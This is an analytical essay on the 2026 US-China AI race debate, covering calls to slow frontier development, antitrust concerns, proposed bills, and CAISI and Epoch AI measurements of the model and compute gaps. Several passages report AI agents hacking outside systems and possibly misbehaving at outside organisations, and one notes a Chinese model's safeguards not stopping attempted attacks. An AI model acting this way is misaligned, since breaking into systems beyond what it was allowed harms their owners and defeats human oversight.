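Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected the slowdown. On 14 September, Trump phoned him while he was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and Huang put the call on speakerphone. Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and said slowing down would only help China. The next day Huang told AI companies to "run as fast as you can", according to a *Guardian* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He said the companies needed no new regulations and should simply hold back products until they knew the products were safe.

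The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had told CNN on 13 September that "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us". Two days later he said companies could slow down if they wanted to and "don't need the government to tell them", as Reuters reported in *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Amodei hadn't proposed a moratorium, which would stop development altogether. Johnson also rejected an international agency to regulate AI, though he expected Trump to discuss the subject with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Bessent said laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China.

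Johnson and Trump did not soften their position when several model sellers asked for restraint, which suggests they were not just repeating whatever the sellers told them. Their use of the race narrative no longer seems to depend on the sellers' support for speed, if it ever did.

The events of September are still a less decisive test than they look. Amodei was asking for a slower pace while insisting that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, so officials heard the same premise from both sides and could disagree about what followed from it. They also kept hearing from Huang, who could get the president on the phone and whose company sells more chips when its customers race. Anthropic was by then a favourite target of Trump's supporters, who had little reason to change their minds at its chief executive's request. Even if officials no longer need suppliers to persuade them, they may have learned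 the argument from suppliers years earlier.

### Self-interest in the call to slow down

Some critics thought the call for restraint was a sales pitch. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Huang had suggested this about the alarm over AI's hacking abilities. The investor Michael Burry called the appeal self-serving and said that warnings of danger work as publicity before a company goes public. He also said there was nothing meaningful to slow down, because large language models weren't artificial general intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with how quickly the models' abilities were growing in 2026, and an agent doesn't need general intelligence to break into a computer network.

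Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, recalled that Amodei had worried about releasing GPT-2, a primitive language model, in 2019. That early false alarm is a reason to check later ones, but OpenAI's agents had carried out attacks, which GPT-2 couldn't do. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, accused the companies of talking about extinction to avoid discussing present harms such as autonomous weapons.

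Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He argues that the industry shouldn't police itself, even if Amodei's concern is sincere. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, made a similar point in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. He said that companies that are ahead want everyone else to slow down, and that none of them will do it.

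A leader gains if everyone slows down equally, because its lead lasts longer. But a company that is behind may also welcome a slowdown, since it could use the time to catch up. Musk and Altman both endorsed the essay. Almost any position could have a selfish motive behind it, so we can't tell from motives who was sincere.

A safety measure is better evidence of a company's sincerity when the company risks or gives up more by taking it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in late September Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings are routine, so this one is weak evidence of sincerity. Giving evaluators employee-like access is somewhat better evidence, because they might find something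 embarrassing. The best evidence would be a long delay to a profitable model while competitors kept releasing theirs.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law makes the second step of Amodei's plan difficult. Competitors generally may not agree to limit what they produce, because customers then get less and pay more. An agreement among AI companies to improve their models more slowly could look like such a limit, even if the companies' only aim was safety. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support, and he asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman thought safety work could go ahead without one.

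On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will need evidence of an agreement, since several executives can praise the same essay without making one. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule. The US Chamber of Commerce found in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

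The dispute weakens Johnson's suggestion that companies can slow themselves down. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to the others, and an agreement to slow down together might be illegal. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid both problems.

Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The administration was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

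Basu also notes that *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu doesn't mention China in connection with those warnings. Companies can neglect safety to beat each other even without a foreign rival.

### Race arguments for safety and security

The race can also be an argument for caution or tighter security, and chip controls are the main example. In Amodei's September plan, a longer lead over China lets democracies slow down more, so chip controls are more compatible with safety than they were in Anthropic's May paper.

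The June executive order made a similar connection. Its supporters could present tests of models' hacking abilities as national defence, which probably helped the plan survive in an administration that disliked AI regulation. Republicans outside the government used the same language. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who chairs the group Humans First, wanted guardrails to protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race". She was responding to Johnson in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026), a Fox News report.

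Rivalry can also be a reason to negotiate. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. Johnson himself had said that the two presidents needed to "make commitments to one another". In November, Amodei applauded the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and asked the United States to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

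Those two aims may conflict. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling China's progress to win a slowdown on both sides. That threat works only if Washington would ease off once China agreed, but Amodei wants to keep the controls in place and get the agreement too. The experts in the *Global Times* article described American calls for speed and for restraint as two ways to contain China, which suggests how this position looks from there.

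If Salib's bargain reopened the Chinese market, Nvidia might gain from an agreement that slowed AI down, provided the extra sales to China outweighed lower spending elsewhere.

### The bills of December 2026

In his November essay, Amodei moved from company promises to proposing laws based on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still ruled out a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

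By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although replacing state laws had been the industry's main request to Congress since 2025.

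Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, the kind of licensing that both versions of Trump's order had ruled out. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

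That last power comes closest to what Amodei asked for. An official deciding how far to slow American companies would need an estimate of their lead over China, and the companies would be among the main sources for it. Embedded evaluators could check the companies' claims about their own models, but not their claims about Chinese ones.

None of the three is law, and any that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse and need reintroducing. Democrats will control the new Congress, so Johnson will no longer decide which bills reach the House floor, but Trump's veto could still block any bill that lacks large majorities. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028, and Anthropic expects AI to match "a country of geniuses" by that year.

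## Measurements of the gap between the United States and China

Anyone can now compare what suppliers claim about China with figures from officials and researchers who sell neither chips nor models. The race narrative combines four separate claims:

- China is close behind.
- China is trying to reach general AI first.
- A small lead would be decisive.
- Safety rules would lose the lead.

Researchers have measured how close China is fairly well. The evidence on the other claims is mostly documents, spending figures and arguments.

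### How far behind Chinese models are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models from both countries. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested. CAISI (2026) found that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months.

CAISI assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is 50% when the two are equal. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then draws one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The lag is the time between the American line reaching a given level and the Chinese line reaching it.

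On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

Both scores have a 95% error range of 28 points either way. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so the American frontier had risen by roughly 460 points in that time, or nearly 60 a month. An error of 28 points therefore equals about two weeks of progress. CAISI gives no error range for the lag, which depends much more on the choice of tests than on this error. On the tests that DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 performed about as well as American models only two months old.

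| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics, public) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private set) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking, built by CAISI) | 71% | 32%, partly estimated |

V4 nearly matches GPT-5.5 on the public tests but is far behind on the others. Developers can train towards a public test, sometimes without meaning to. A test also can't show how far apart models are if they all score above 90%. To avoid picking flattering tests itself, CAISI chose its list before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly.

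DeepSeek also sells models, and its own figures made its product look six months more advanced than CAISI's figures did. An American supplier that wanted the gap with China to look small would only need to quote DeepSeek's figures.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused similar alarm in July. Analysts said it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Days later CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of its hacking ability. K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The tests covered only hacking, so the analysts could still have been right about other skills.

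Reports from the autumn disagree about whether the gap is closing. In September, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described Chinese laboratories catching up through greater efficiency, though federal agencies accused six of them of training on American models. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was warning that Chinese laboratories could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The technology analyst Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

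Most suppliers' claims about models are compatible with these figures. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the US lead "not wide" in 2025, and Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it was at least several months. Jensen Huang's claim that China is "nanoseconds behind" is not compatible with them, though he may not have meant it literally.

These measurements cover only models that the public can use. CAISI's trend lines leave out restricted systems such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the true American lead in April may have been longer, though Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models.

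### How much computing power China has

The gap in computing power is much wider. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records show roughly where the chips go next. The research group Epoch AI combines those records with estimates of China's own production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A Taiwanese news article, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

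Epoch AI also counts chips by owner. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This figure leaves out smuggled chips, which are the largest source of uncertainty.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling to China in two ways, measuring it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. One method starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged in indictments and news reports to have gone missing or left legal supply chains. The researchers discount this figure for false or exaggerated allegations, then scale it up to account for undetected smuggling. They assume that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but allow for a range of 10%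 to 80%. This gives a central estimate of 530,000. The other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each one sells, and gives 700,000.

Combining the two gives 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Adding the 5% that Chinese companies owned legally brings China's share to about 8%. That share would be roughly 6% at the low end of the smuggling range and 12% even at the high end.

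Two earlier estimates of smuggling, from the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, fall within Epoch's range. But the three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of the CNAS method for its count of sellers. Trade records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such mismatches can have innocent causes, but the size of this one is consistent with large-scale smuggling.

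None of these figures covers chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, tries to include all the computing power available to Chinese firms. It projects that the United States will have six to seven times as much in 2027 if current arrangements continue or Washington makes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies. Strict enforcement, with no H200 sales, would raise that to 12 times. By 2030 the ratio could range from 3 to 17, depending on American policy and how many chips China makes.

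China's production of AI chips is still small. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output of AI computing power could fall from less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared the two companies' published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

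Huang has nevertheless said that China is right behind the United States. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million of its own chips to China alone. If Huang was talking about chips, he was exaggerating in a way that helps his case for selling them to China.

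### What China is trying to do

China's State Council published its main plan for spreading AI, the AI Plus Initiative, in August 2025. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It never mentions artificial general intelligence, while the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, cautiously mentions exploring general AI.

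Some Chinese companies have stated much bolder goals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described general AI as his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that general AI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the two countries' race to superintelligence is largely a fiction. He accepts that they compete over AI but doubts that China's government is making an all-out effort to build superintelligence and use it to dominate the world. Chinese policy concentrates on putting AI to use, and there is no sign of the centralized computing power such a project would need. He also warns that belief in the race can be self-fulfilling, because an American sprint might provoke a Chinese one.

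Test results and business figures fit his argument. CAISI ranked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as the best Chinese model in November 2025 and DeepSeek's V4 as the best in April 2026, so the lead passed from one company to a rival. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and a government running a Manhattan Project would probably have built something bigger.

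Government spending is harder to interpret. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that China's government-led funding for AI probably exceeded that of American federal and state governments, and that private investment was far larger in the United States. This gives some support to Alexandr Wang's claim that China's government spends more on AI, but not to his ten-to-one ratio.

People who see a real contest have a good reply to much of this, which is that a country with a tenth of the world's computing power would have to concentrate on efficiency and practical uses whatever its goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choices to both Beijing's priorities and constraints on the industry. If constraints are the main reason, China might pursue general AI much harder as soon as it had the chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues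 that this is why export controls matter, since advanced AI is the real prize and needs vast amounts of computing power.

Dan Wang adds that China has the means for such an effort. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, and it has more researchers. He used to think China was better placed in the long run if it could solve its chip shortage. He has become less sure, because the shortage is getting worse and Chinese entrepreneurs have to fear their own government. Some Chinese researchers expect to reach general intelligence by combining AI with robots, which would make progress in chatbots a poor guide to how hard they are trying.

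Beijing's restrictions on buying H20s and H200s help distinguish between the two views. A government that believed the next two or three years would decide the contest should have bought as many of these chips as it could. China's government apparently cared more about building its own chip industry than about getting the most computing power immediately. This is strong evidence against a state sprint in 2025 and 2026, though it would be stronger if Chinese companies hadn't also been renting and smuggling better chips.

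China's armed forces can gain from AI even if nobody in Beijing wants superintelligence. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, concluded that Chinese leaders want self-sufficiency in technology partly to prepare for a possible conflict with the United States over Taiwan. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument doesn't resolve this concern, though the concern would exist even without a race to general AI. An army needs reliable systems for targeting, logistics and reconnaissance, and may get more from an older model it has tested than from the newest one.

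Outsiders have measured hacking better than any other ability with military uses. CAISI and the British institute gave K3 tasks such as turning a known software weakness into a working attack. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, but much worse than the leading American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Anyone can download and run such a model, so a government or criminal gang could use thousands of copies without the developer noticing. The scores measure what one model can do in a test, but an attacker with many copies, skilled operators and stolen access could do more.

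### Whether a small lead would be decisive

The main argument that a short lead could be decisive is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human help. If that happened quickly, a laboratory eight months ahead could make its lead impossible to close. Whether this will happen is, according to Rhodium Group, the fundamental question in the debate over chip controls. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect it to, while Huang and others expect AI's help with research to be one more step in ordinary progress. Full self-improvement hasn't happened yet, so nobody has measured its effect.

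Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that computing power matters more than a few months of research. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one, which he thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good AI. This is close to a square-root rule, where four times the computing power would double the speed. The rule is plausible because researchers can't run every experiment at once, but it is an assumption.

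If American laboratories had been progressing almost twice as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should have been growing quickly, but CAISI's trend lines show a lead of roughly eight months. Chinese laboratories probably keep up by learning from American work, partly through distillation. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI takes over more of the research, so his argument could still prove right about the next few years.

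*The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil, also treats computing power as the basis of future national power and warns that democracies have a "narrow window to pull ahead". Jeffrey Ding's research on how slowly earlier technologies spread suggests otherwise, and it at least draws on past cases.

### What safety rules would cost

Nobody has measured how many months an American safety rule would take off the lead, but Parrack offers a way to think about it. If a laboratory has 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese rival and equally good AI, it can match the rival's research speed with about 29% of its computing power. It could use much of the rest for safety, security and serving customers. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies couldn't. If a nine-to-one American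 advantage were split equally among five companies, each would still have almost twice as much computing power as all of China. The objection is stronger if one company lags or most of its chips are used to serve customers.

He also argues that haste has caused setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and the company notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved. This shows that carelessness can delay a laboratory, but not that a particular rule would have prevented the delay or that following the rule would have taken less time.

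Chinese developers also face regulation. Recorded Future judged in 2025 that China's regulations probably slowed its companies, but only in making products for the public, so the regulations were unlikely to hold back frontier research.

An American rule that delayed releases could make the American lead look smaller than it was, because CAISI dates models by their public release. If government testers held every new American model for 90 days, the measured lead would fall from about eight months to five, even if American laboratories were training new models as fast as before. Officials could mistake the delay for Chinese progress.

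Rules are also easier to justify if the rival is careless, and the test results are mixed on this point. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did but seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese models with downloadable weights. Users who run such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards in any case.

### Who can check the claims

In 1961, satellite photographs showed analysts which suspected missile sites were empty. CAISI's tests of Chinese models are the closest modern equivalent. CAISI can download many of the best ones and run them on chips it controls, so it doesn't have to rely on the developers' claims. Belief in the missile gap lasted nearly four years, whereas CAISI published its results for V4 and K3 within weeks of testing or launch.

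CAISI sells nothing, but it isn't wholly disinterested. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as the industry's main point of contact in government and as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. A finding that American models are far ahead helps American companies sell abroad, while a finding that China is catching up could help CAISI's budget. These interests favor opposite findings, and other researchers can repeat the tests that use public questions because CAISI publishes its method. British testers took part in the work on K3. American frontier models are harder to check because most are closed and testers need the developer's permission to access one before release.

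The estimates of computing power depend more on suppliers. Epoch AI's ownership figures rely on company disclosures and outside analysts, according to its *AI Chip Owners*. Its totals for chip sales come from earnings reports, company statements and the media, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that Nvidia made more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, so errors in Nvidia's accounts would affect every estimate of the total. Nvidia's sales totals are fairly trustworthy, but its information about where the chips end up is less so. Epoch's largest smuggling cases include 50,000 chips that Megaspeed imported but that were missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's data centres.

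Customs records don't come from suppliers, but smugglers can falsify them, and they don't show who rents a chip after it arrives. Figures for older chips are even less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the 2022 controls, but Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and nobody knows exactly what share went to China.

Many organisations also repeat the same few estimates. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data to compare computing power by country, and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because they covered only verified systems. An official who reads the same ratio in a central bank's note and a think tank's report may think two independent sources agree, when both used the same data.

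Secret models are harder to count than missile launchers. Analysts can identify a launcher from a photograph, and building one takes concrete, roads and months of work in one place, while a model is a set of files that someone can copy to another building in hours. Analysts can use satellite photographs to estimate a data centre's size, but not to tell whether its chips are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. The only reliable way to learn what a model can do is to run it, which its owner can refuse to allow.

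Intentions are even harder to measure, because leaders can change them without building anything. In the 1960s, American forecasts were too low even though counts of Soviet silos were accurate, and some of the best evidence about Soviet plans came from people such as Oleg Penkovskiy.
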